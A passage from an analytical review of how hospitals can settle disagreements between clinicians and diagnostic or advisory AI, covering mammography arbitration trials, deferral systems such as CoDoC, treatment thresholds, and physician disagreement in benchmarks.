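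Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a follow-up to ScreenTrustCAD, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*. If a panel demands stronger evidence from the AI than from a radiologist, it will recall only the most suspicious of the AI's cases, and a larger share of the women it recalls will have cancer. They found this pattern. They concluded that panels may recall too few of the women whom AI flags, so trials may underestimate the benefit of AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

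By the same reasoning, Lehnen's figures suggest the opposite, that this panel was not too strict with the AI. It recalled 149 of the 861 women whom only the AI had flagged (17%), and 10 of the 149 (7%) had cancer. It recalled 689 of the 1,403 women whom at least one radiologist had flagged (49%), and 105 of the 689 (15%) had cancer. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI, because the second group includes women whom both radiologists had flagged, and they are the most likely to have cancer. The figures don't show how many cancers the panel dismissed, because Lehnen and colleagues counted as healthy every woman it did not recall.

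The outcomes of many women in PRAIM are also unknown. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after entering a normal reading and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That means 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 18% of all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. If 5% of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, the rejections would have delayed about 58 diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check the real number after two to three years of follow-up.

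Arbitration also has to protect women when the AI misses a cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had labeled normal. In Lehnen's study, the AI scored 13 of the 115 cancers too low to reach the conference. The cancers also differed in type, which a simple count would not show. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type, whereas all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slower-growing type.

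### What the arbitrator should see

A blinded tie-breaker, as in Berger's calculation, judges the case without knowing either answer, and so cannot favor a colleague over a machine. But blinding also withholds useful information. If the AI has marked a faint distortion in one corner of the image, a second radiologist who doesn't see the mark may overlook the distortion just as the first one did. The AI then loses two to one, although neither radiologist has considered its evidence.

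An arbitrator who sees both opinions can examine the mark for a reason to reject it, but may instead reject it because of where it came from. Blinded tie-breakers in the pooled data rejected 47% of wrong answers, while the NHS pairs, who saw both opinions, overruled 74% of wrong flags. This does not show that seeing both opinions helps, because 93% of the cases they arbitrated involved no cancer, and an arbitrator who dismissed every flag would have overruled all the wrong ones.

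None of these studies randomly assigned arbitrators to work blinded or unblinded. A sensible compromise would be for arbitrators to work blinded first and then unblinded. The NHS pairs looked at the images before they saw the two opinions. If arbitrators also record a decision before seeing the opinions, the center can later check how often they spotted a cancer unaided and then dismissed it. The center could also present the two opinions in the same format, without identifying the AI's. That would be difficult with current software, because the AI draws boxes on the image and NHS readers write on paper.

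### One arbitrator or a panel

Like a panel of language models, a panel of clinicians can correct one person's oversight only if its members judge independently. The 84% accuracy for three colleagues in the table at the start of this section assumes that they do.

Another problem with the German conference is that, when only the AI has flagged a mammogram, two of the three members are the radiologists who have just called the image normal. The NHS study instead gave each case to a new pair, who had no earlier decision in that study to defend.

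In a Hungarian program described in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, a single radiologist reviewed mammograms that both readers had passed but the AI had flagged. The program found 24 more cancers with 70 more recalls, or about three extra recalls for each extra cancer. Lehnen's panel needed about 15. The single reviewer looks far more efficient, but the two programs used different AI systems and screened different women, so the difference may have little to do with the number of reviewers. A trial could settle the question by randomly dividing the same pool of AI-flagged cases between a single reviewer and a panel.

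### Another test instead of another opinion

A second clinician looks at the same image as the first and may miss the same thing. A different test can provide evidence that neither the clinician nor the model had, which may be why the UK cardiologists in the survey described earlier most often said they would order one. Breast screening already works this way, with women recalled for further tests such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). For every 1,000 women screened with AI in PRAIM, about 37 were recalled, about 10 had a biopsy and 7 had cancer. For most of the recalled women, more imaging settled the question without a biopsy.

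The same figures also show the harm of recalls. About 30 of the 37 women went through the worry of a recall but did not have cancer, and about four had a biopsy that found none. A radiologist who dismisses a doubtful flag spares a healthy woman that worry and a possible biopsy.

A cheap and fairly accurate test could make it easier to follow up dismissed flags. Suppose the 2,400 women whose flags the NHS arbitrators dismissed had an extra scan that detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. It would flag about 315 of them, including 84 of the 93 with cancer, and only the women it flagged would need to consider a biopsy. These accuracies are hypothetical and probably too high, because some of the 93 cancers were found years later and may not have been visible on any scan at the time.

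*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a randomized trial of this approach. The researchers invited women with a negative mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to MRI or no MRI. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers over 27 months. That is a better test than counting the cancers MRI finds, since a very sensitive scan will also find tumors that would never have caused harm. MRI is expensive and qualified staff are scarce, so a program could offer it only to the women with the highest scores.

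Warren and colleagues also suggest that a program could recall women directly when the AI is very confident, so that arbitrators cannot dismiss those flags. Arbitrators could then no longer catch the AI's confident false alarms, so the program would first need to check how often such flags are correct.

The other option is to follow up earlier. British women normally wait three years for their next mammogram, but a woman whose flag the arbitrators dismissed could return after one. By then a growing tumor may be easier to see, and the radiologist can compare the two images. Most of these women would make an unnecessary extra visit, and some would spend the year worrying. Those who do have cancer would wait a year longer than with immediate tests, but could be diagnosed up to two years earlier than on the usual schedule. This works only for diseases that develop slowly, since a patient needs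 an answer the same day if a radiologist and an AI disagree about a blood clot in the lung.

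## Deciding in advance whose judgment counts

Arbitration takes a second clinician's time in every disagreement. A hospital can instead decide, before any patient arrives, how much the clinician's opinion and the model's will each count. It can combine the two opinions with a formula, send each patient to whichever is likely to be more accurate, or hand a whole task to one of them. All three approaches rely on records of how well the clinician and the model did with earlier patients.

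### Weighing two opinions by their track records

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A clinician with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity says a patient does not have it, and a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity predicts that the patient does. Before either answer is known, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. Each answer multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often that answer occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without it.

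The model says yes to 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, a ratio of 18. The clinician says no to 20% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, a ratio of about 0.22. If their errors are independent given the patient's true condition, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{0.20}{0.90} = \frac{4}{99}$$

Odds of 4 to 99 mean a 3.9% probability of disease. The model's output alone would give a probability of 15.4%. The same calculation for 10,000 patients gives all four combinations.

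| Model | Clinician | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72 | about 50 | 59% |
| Yes | No | 18 | about 446 | 3.9% |
| No | Yes | 8 | about 941 | 0.8% |
| No | No | 2 | about 8,465 | 0.02% |

The model is right in about two-thirds of the disagreements, but almost only when it predicts no disease. Always following the model because it is more accurate would therefore mean treating about 446 healthy patients as sick to find 18 sick ones. Always following the clinician would miss those 18. The formula puts the risk for this group as a whole at 3.9%, nearly four times the starting risk, so the hospital may be justified in a third choice, which is to order another cheap test.

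Correlated errors can raise or lower the 3.9% probability. If the clinician also misses every sick patient whom the model misses, the model catches only 10 of the clinician's misses instead of 18, and the probability falls to 2.2%. If the clinician also wrongly suspects half of the healthy patients whom the model flags, fewer of the patients whom only the model flags are healthy, and the probability rises to 6.8%. Those shared false alarms have a larger effect when both say yes, lowering the probability of disease from 59% to about 23%.

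A hospital can avoid the independence assumption by counting how often patients had the disease after each combination of answers. This takes a lot of data, because even among 10,000 patients, only 18 would have the disease and be flagged by the model alone.

Clinicians can supply observations that the software lacks, instead of making a separate diagnosis that they then have to defend. A 2016 study, *An automated tuberculosis screening strategy combining X-ray-based computer-aided detection and clinical information*, combined software's score for a chest X-ray with findings such as HIV status, temperature and lung sounds. The combination was more accurate than either source alone. At a setting that caught 95% of tuberculosis cases, it correctly ruled out the disease in 49% of the people who didn't have it.

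### Sending each case to the clinician or the model

A deferral rule sends each case to the clinician or the model, whichever is expected to be more accurate on it. The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

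CoDoC is added to an existing diagnostic model and does not use the images. As DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* explains, CoDoC needs the model's confidence score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading, and the true answer from a biopsy or other follow-up for each past case. The hospital chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms. CoDoC then estimates, for each score, whether the clinician or the model did better.

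The next table shows the idea with invented numbers, counting every error equally. The model answers yes at scores of 0.5 and above.

| Model's score | Past disagreements | Clinician right | Who decides for new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 50 | 4 | Model |
| 0.2–0.5 | 40 | 22 | Clinician |
| 0.5–0.8 | 60 | 41 | Clinician |
| 0.8–1 | 30 | 5 | Model |

Always following the model would settle 108 of these 180 disagreements correctly, always following the clinician would settle 72, and following the rule settles 134. Real records contain few sick patients at any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets but helped with fewer than about 1,000 training cases.

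Once the rule is in place, most disagreements never come up. If a new patient's score falls in the clinician's range, the clinician reads the image without AI. Otherwise the model's answer stands and no clinician looks at the image.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women, sending deferred cases to the usual two readers and arbitrator.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
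|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The preprint's headline figure is 25% fewer false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 21%. The setting that found more cancers would also have raised about 10 more false alarms per 1,000 women. Dvijotham and colleagues called its specificity no worse than the readers' because their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, which is generous for a screening program that recalls fewer than 5% of women.

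Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that had scored chest X-rays for tuberculosis from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5 points for three of the systems, but the other two were so much better than the radiologists that it added nothing. Even a version of CoDoC trained on the test answers could hardly improve on those two, so there was almost no range of scores in which asking a radiologist would have helped. A hospital could run this check on its own records before building a deferral system.

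All of these results came from readings that clinicians had already made in ordinary practice. With CoDoC in use, a radiologist would see mainly the cases that are hard for the model, and would know this. They might read more carefully or tire sooner.

### What followed CoDoC

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested deferral, in which software chooses whose judgment to use for each case, on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. Radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time, the AI alone 92.0% and radiologists with AI 92.3%. Ordinary deferral, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was also right 92.0% of the time. When the software could also choose a radiologist with AI advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists read 38% of cases.

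That is a surprisingly large gain from three options that each score about 92%. Sun and colleagues had merged the answers of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, which hides the differences between real ones. A version given only the abnormality in question also reached 97.5%, so the gain seems to come from something like a fixed list of whose judgment to use for each abnormality. A hospital could print such a list on one page, but a list drawn from 324 images may not work elsewhere.

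Other researchers have applied deferral to language models. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system by Strong and colleagues that passes uncertain cases to a clinician along with written reasons for and against the diagnosis. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds the option of asking for missing information first. It used synthetic cases and notes that no clinically validated standard exists for when a model should defer. Without one, a model that defers too often can look safe while delaying care and adding to clinicians' work.

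### Hiding advice that is unlikely to help

Software can also leave every decision to the clinician but hide the model's advice when it is more likely to mislead than help. Ding-Yu Wang and colleagues simulated this approach in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023). In such simulations, researchers collect answers from clinicians and a model, then calculate what the team would have decided if the software had hidden some of the advice.

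How much this could help depends on the clinician. In the earlier example of 300 disagreements, the model was right in 225 and the clinician in 75. If the software hides 60% of the wrong advice and 10% of the correct advice, a clinician who accepts 20% of wrong advice and 34% of correct advice avoids 9 errors but loses about 8 corrections, too small a benefit to justify using it. A clinician who accepts 70% of wrong advice and 80% of correct advice avoids about 32 errors and loses 18 corrections.

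These calculations assume that a clinician who isn't shown the AI's advice decides as if there were no AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. Each treated nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The AI gave a separate prediction for each cause. Some clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the predictions chosen to be hidden.

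| | Treatment decision right | Treated without having the condition | Had the condition but went untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Saw the AI's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Saw the message instead | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have thought the message meant the AI had found nothing, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not. Among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, missed treatment was 13 points higher than without AI. It was only 2 points higher among those who had used them, but the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

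The software in this experiment had access to the right answers, so a real system would hide wrong predictions less reliably. But the clinicians still saw predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the hidden one. CoDoC may not have this effect because it hides all predictions in a deferred case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from the experiment that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it". That is slightly overstated, since accuracy was somewhat higher when the wrong predictions were hidden than when clinicians saw them, but a hospital does need to count missed treatments separately.

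### Predicting a disagreement before it happens

In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) proposed using a second model to predict whether the radiologist will disagree with the first model. The prediction determines how the software presents each possible finding on a chest X-ray.

| Prediction | What the radiologist has to do |
|---|---|
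| Disagreement about a serious finding | Answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Disagreement about a less serious finding | Look at it and add it if appropriate |
| Agreement that a finding is present | Nothing, unless they want to remove it from the report |
| Agreement that a finding is absent | Nothing, unless they search for it and add it |

If the radiologist then overrules a trustworthy prediction about a serious finding, the software sends the case to a second reader, who judges whether the patient has it without seeing the radiologist's answer or the model's.

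Sanchez and colleagues studied reports on 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital that used an AI tool called DrAid. One radiologist wrote more than 99% of the reports. They give an average disagreement rate of 6.5% per finding, although the rates they list for individual findings average 5.3%. The AI and the radiologist disagreed 27% of the time on whether the X-ray showed anything at all. These figures probably understate disagreement, because the radiologist saw the AI's findings before writing the report.

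The researchers estimated that the new display would reduce radiologists' work by 4.8%. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, using random draws because nobody had built the model for predicting disagreement, and assigning a plausible amount of work to each click and look. The draws wrongly predicted disagreement in 3% of the cases where there was none. If that error rate had been 1%, work would have fallen by about 10%, but at 10% it would have risen by 12%.

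The design also has a weakness that better predictions would not fix. A model that predicts disagreement learns what the radiologist will say, and the radiologist may be wrong. If the radiologist and the AI tend to make the same mistake, the software correctly predicts that they will agree and automatically puts the mistake in the report.

### Sorting tasks instead of patients

A hospital can also set one rule for a whole task. In *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* (2026), Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu propose sorting tasks into four zones, based on the relative accuracy of clinicians and AI and how much their errors overlap. The zones are human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution.

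Overlap between the clinician's errors and the model's matters most when the two are about equally accurate. If each misjudges 15 of 100 patients on a yes-or-no question, they disagree on 30 patients when they share no errors, but on only 6 when they share 12. To catch those 12 shared errors, someone would also have to review cases on which they agree.

Tasks have to be sorted separately for each product and clinic. In Dhaka, the same X-ray task would have been AI-dominant with two of the systems, while radiologists still had something to add to the other three.

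### The case for letting the model decide alone

In August 2026, the health policy professor Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that the AI-dominant zone will soon be large. They say in the opening, which Khosla Ventures reproduced in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that when AI is consistently better than people, a physician who stays involved to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

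The arithmetic supports their argument if its premises hold. In the earlier example, the model alone was right 90% of the time, but the clinician and model together were right 81% of the time. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes their other evidence. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. The argument excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

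They also have money at stake. According to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare. Prasad replies in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would like every such article paired with a rebuttal by someone who does not. These interests are a reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they do not make the arithmetic wrong.

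A more serious objection is that much of the evidence for AI covers measurable steps in care, often with simulated patients, rather than whether patients end up better off. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that improving the first does not necessarily improve the second. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which care improved on the measured steps but treatment failures did not clearly fall. But that trial cannot settle the matter, because clinicians kept control and often did not follow the advice in full. Emanuel could fairly say that it shows the failure of the hybrid he criticizes.

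John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, pointed to a *Nature* study in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. A physician's presence might solve this problem. Written cases avoid it because someone has already asked the right questions. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his prediction is about the next four years.

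The case for AI alone is strongest for narrow tasks in which the model receives the same information as the clinicians who would otherwise do the work, clearly outperforms them, and does no worse than they do in any group of cases. The two tuberculosis systems came close to meeting these conditions. Making the case for open-ended care would require comparing patients' outcomes under AI alone with their outcomes under physicians. Some products already fall between AI alone and a clinician deciding. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025. UpDoc gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on their insulin dose, within limits that a clinician sets.

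### When patients, equipment or the model change

A rule fixed in advance stays the same while the conditions behind it change.

| Rule | If the patients change | If the equipment or the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios | The same two answers imply a different risk | The ratios in the formula are out of date |
| Deferral | The model is confidently wrong about patients who were rare in the records | Scores shift, and the wrong cases go to the clinician |
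| Hiding advice | Errors appear at scores that used to be reliable | The software hides good advice and shows bad advice |
| Predicting disagreement | Errors go into reports automatically where the software wrongly expects agreement | The predictions describe disagreements with the old model |
| One party decides alone | That party may no longer be the better one | The same, with no second opinion to reveal it |

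In the example at the start of this section, a "yes" from the model and a "no" from the clinician meant a 3.9% probability of disease. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same two answers mean a 31% probability. A hospital that had simplified its formula to "side with the clinician" would dismiss a sick patient in almost a third of such disagreements at that clinic.

Some differences between patients also make the model less accurate. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* found that CAD4TB, a program that scores X-rays for tuberculosis, was significantly less accurate in people who had previously had the disease, probably because of the scars it leaves. A deferral rule based only on the score cannot distinguish an old scar from a new infection. But scores can sometimes help identify patients for whom a model is less accurate. CoDoC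 deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the mammography model did worse, even though it wasn't given their ages.

When a rule relies on a score threshold, a software update can change which patients it flags. In rural South Africa, *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* compared two versions of CAD4TB with a radiologist. Version 5 matched the radiologist's sensitivity at a threshold score of 39 to 40, and version 6 at 47 to 48. A clinic that installed version 6 and kept a threshold of 40 would send more people for sputum tests than it intended. New equipment can have a similar effect, and may be one reason the two London screening services had to reset the threshold of Google's AI.

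Retraining the rule on local patients can help. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their mammography model to a new American population, its accuracy fell. They retrained only CoDoC, not the model, using 8,783 local cases. Specificity was then 91.2% at the same sensitivity as the local radiologists, whose specificity was 88.0%.

The hospital first has to notice that something has changed, which is harder under deferral because there are no disagreements to count when the model decides alone. To get some, the hospital could have clinicians read a random 2% of those cases without seeing the model's answer. If the model handles 10,000 cases a month, that means 200 extra readings. If clinicians normally disagree with the model on about 20 of those 200, a month with 40 disagreements would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The hospital could then suspend the rule while it checks the disputed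 cases against a reference standard.

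## Disagreements about treatment that accuracy cannot settle

A hospital can use its records to decide whose diagnosis to trust, because a scan or a biopsy eventually shows who was right. Treatment decisions often can't be checked this way, because nobody sees what would have happened if the patient had received a different treatment. Even if two people knew the exact odds, they could disagree about whether a small chance of cure justifies months of side effects.

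### Three kinds of disagreement

| Disagreement about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A present fact | Does the patient have a blood clot in the lung? | A scan |
| A future risk | How likely is another clot if the patient stops taking a blood thinner? | Each party's past predictions, compared with what happened to similar patients |
| What to do | Should the patient stop taking it? | Evidence about the drug's benefits and harms, and the patient's view of how bad each outcome would be |

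One patient's outcome is weak evidence of who estimated a future risk correctly. If the clinician estimated a 5% risk of a new clot and the model estimated 15%, a clot could occur under either estimate. Among 1,000 similar patients, the clinician's estimate implies 50 clots and the model's implies 150, so the hospital could tell which was closer by counting the clots.

Acting on a correct finding does not always help the patient. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's reproductive health, cites a trial in which doctors detected a rise in CA-125, a blood marker of ovarian cancer, earlier than usual. They therefore started chemotherapy earlier, but their patients did not live longer.

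### The treatment threshold

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment does more good than harm on average. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the rule. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and $H$ the net harm of treating one who does not. If the probability of disease is $p$, treatment brings an expected benefit of $pB$ and an expected harm of $(1-p)H$. The benefit is larger when

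$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Suppose a clinician and a model both estimate a 15% probability that a patient is sick. The clinician believes that treating a sick patient does three times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, which gives a treatment threshold of 25%. The model's developer assumed nine times as much good, which gives a threshold of 10%. The table applies both ratios to 100 such patients, counting the harm of treating one healthy patient as 1.

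| | Threshold | Benefit to 15 sick patients | Harm to 85 healthy patients | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 25% | 45 | 85 | No |
| Model | 10% | 135 | 85 | Yes |

A more accurate model would not end this disagreement unless it moved the probability below 10% or above 25%.

A developer also cannot find the right threshold by looking for the most accurate one. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. They assume that missing a cancer leads to 80 more cases of severe illness or death per 100 women than detecting it, and that unnecessary surgery leads to 5 per 100. The threshold is then 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Their published figures imply the following results for 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer.

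| Threshold | Women classified correctly | Cancers missed | Unnecessary operations | Women severely harmed by these errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 762 | 8 | 230 | about 18 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 862 | 49 | 89 | about 44 |

The more accurate threshold does more than twice as much harm, because it gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equal weight. The harm values are only illustrative, and a hospital with long waiting lists might assign a higher value to unnecessary operations, since they delay treatment for other patients.

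Whether to treat a patient who already has a condition may depend on the risk of a later event. Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend treating when that risk exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events the treatment prevents. In an invented example, a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots. The threshold is 2.5% for a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot, and 7.5% for one who considers it three times as bad. If both have a 5% risk of another clot, only the first would be treated.

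The clinician and the model may still agree on the next step if a useful test exists. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, should treat without testing above the higher one, and should test first between the two. A clinician and a model that disagree about whether to treat a patient with a 15% probability of disease could both favor testing first.

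### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

Both $B$ and $H$ combine facts with values. How often a drug causes bleeding is a fact, even if nobody knows it precisely, but how bad a bleed would be is a value judgment. In sepsis, the patient's survival is usually the goal for both the clinician and the model, and they disagree about which treatment is more likely to achieve it.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied such disagreements with 24 intensive care clinicians from a US academic hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, six advanced practice providers and three fellows in training. Each thought aloud while deciding whether to change the intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) of four real patients from past records. They decided the first case without AI and the other three with it.

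The AI had learned from the records of 18,143 patients. It sorted patients into 750 groups by condition and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when its recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

Clinicians in the study responded to the AI's advice in four ways. The partial-influence column below contains the decisions left after subtracting those in which the AI had no influence and those in which the clinician switched completely to its advice.

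| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | No influence | Partial influence | Complete switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the advice | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiated | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Took all of it or none | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Always accepted at least part | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Clinicians who negotiated might accept the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or agree with the treatment but change the dose. Some changed the timing, including one who wanted to give fluids first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond.

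Such responses make acceptance hard to measure. Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's advice on both treatments about 42% of the time, but they had switched to it completely in only 17% of decisions. They would have chosen the same treatment anyway in many of the other matches, since decisions made without AI matched its advice 33% of the time. Only 24 decisions were made without AI, so the rise from 33% to 42% could easily be due to chance.

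Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because clinicians who negotiated saw several reasonable options and could adjust the advice to the patient. But the AI had estimated the value of a particular combination of doses, so a clinician who accepts the fluids and leaves out the vasopressor has chosen a different treatment, which may be better or worse than the AI's plan or the clinician's original one.

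The study could not show who chose best because it had no correct answer to compare decisions with. Instead, the researchers compared them with the AI's advice, with what the patient's own clinicians had done, and with what most attending physicians in the study chose without AI. The clinicians treating a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure had increased the vasopressor and left the fluids unchanged. Most attendings in the study preferred the opposite, which the AI also recommended. Whether the AI was right about her depends on which clinicians the researchers use as the standard.

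### When physicians are the reference standard

Researchers often rely on physicians' opinions when no better evidence exists. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined how consistent such opinions are in HealthBench, a dataset for testing language models on health questions. Physicians, usually two per case, judged whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. If they had approved answers at random at the overall rate of 77%, they would have disagreed in about 35%.

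This disagreement limits the score any model can achieve on the same questions, because a model can match only one of two physicians who give opposite answers. With two physicians per case, even the best possible answers would match about 89% of their individual judgments. A model that scored 85% would therefore be close to the maximum, and many of its apparent errors would be answers that matched one physician but not the other.

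Biopsies have this problem too, because a pathologist has to interpret them. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall and 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

Missing information seems to cause some of the disagreement in HealthBench. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% when medicine itself had no clear answer, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. A clinician who disagrees with a model should therefore first check that both have the same information. This may not resolve much, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The 13.4% also measures disagreement about how to grade written answers, not about which treatment to choose. Two physicians can both approve an answer that admits uncertainty while preferring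 different treatments.

### The values in a model's advice

Physicians with the same facts can still disagree because they weigh values differently. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the physician had to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which might prevent harm but would override the patient's wishes. Twenty-five US physicians answered each dilemma once, and 12 language models answered each one ten times.

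The physicians were divided in 24 of the 50 dilemmas, with neither option supported by more than 70% of them. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. Its answers did not vary more where physicians were more divided, and the average correlation between model variability and physician disagreement was −0.005.

An individual physician might be as consistent as a model, but no one tested this by asking physicians the same question ten times. The larger concern is how many patients receive advice from the same model. If physicians split 55 to 45 over a treatment, 100 patients who each see a different physician will get a mixture of advice, but nearly all of them may get the same recommendation if they consult one model. A clinician also can't discover that a decision depends on values by asking the model again. The written explanations are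 more useful for this because they usually included values on both sides before the recommendation.

Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. The weights for eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians' weights. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes 6–13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

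These percentages depend on judgments about which values each option promotes. When other physicians relabeled the options, the ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The relabeling had less effect on the finding that some models differed from the physicians much more than others did. But the physicians were volunteers, mostly recruited through academic medical centers, and their priorities may differ from those of patients.

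### Checking a reason to override

A clinician may have a good reason to override advice that was sensible given the model's information. In the sepsis study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient. Raising the patient's legs, for example, sends blood back towards the heart and helps to show whether more fluid would work. But in the study they had roughly the same data as the AI, so no bedside finding could justify their overrides.

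To check whether extra knowledge justifies an override, a clinician can take three steps:

1. State the fact and check whether the model already had it.
2. Decide whether it changes the probability of disease, the likely effect of treatment or the patient's preference.
3. Work out whether the change is large enough to cross the treatment threshold.

The patient has a 15% probability of disease, and the model's treatment threshold is 10%. If the clinician observes something that occurs in 40% of patients with the disease and 80% of those without it, the odds of disease halve and the probability falls to about 8%, which would justify withholding treatment. An observation that occurs in 60% and 70% would lower the probability only to about 13%, so the model's advice to treat should stand. The effect is smaller still if the observation reflects something the model has already taken into account.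 For example, a patient may look faint because of low blood pressure that is already in the record.

If a patient refuses surgery, the clinician can override a model's advice to operate, even if the model's diagnosis is correct.

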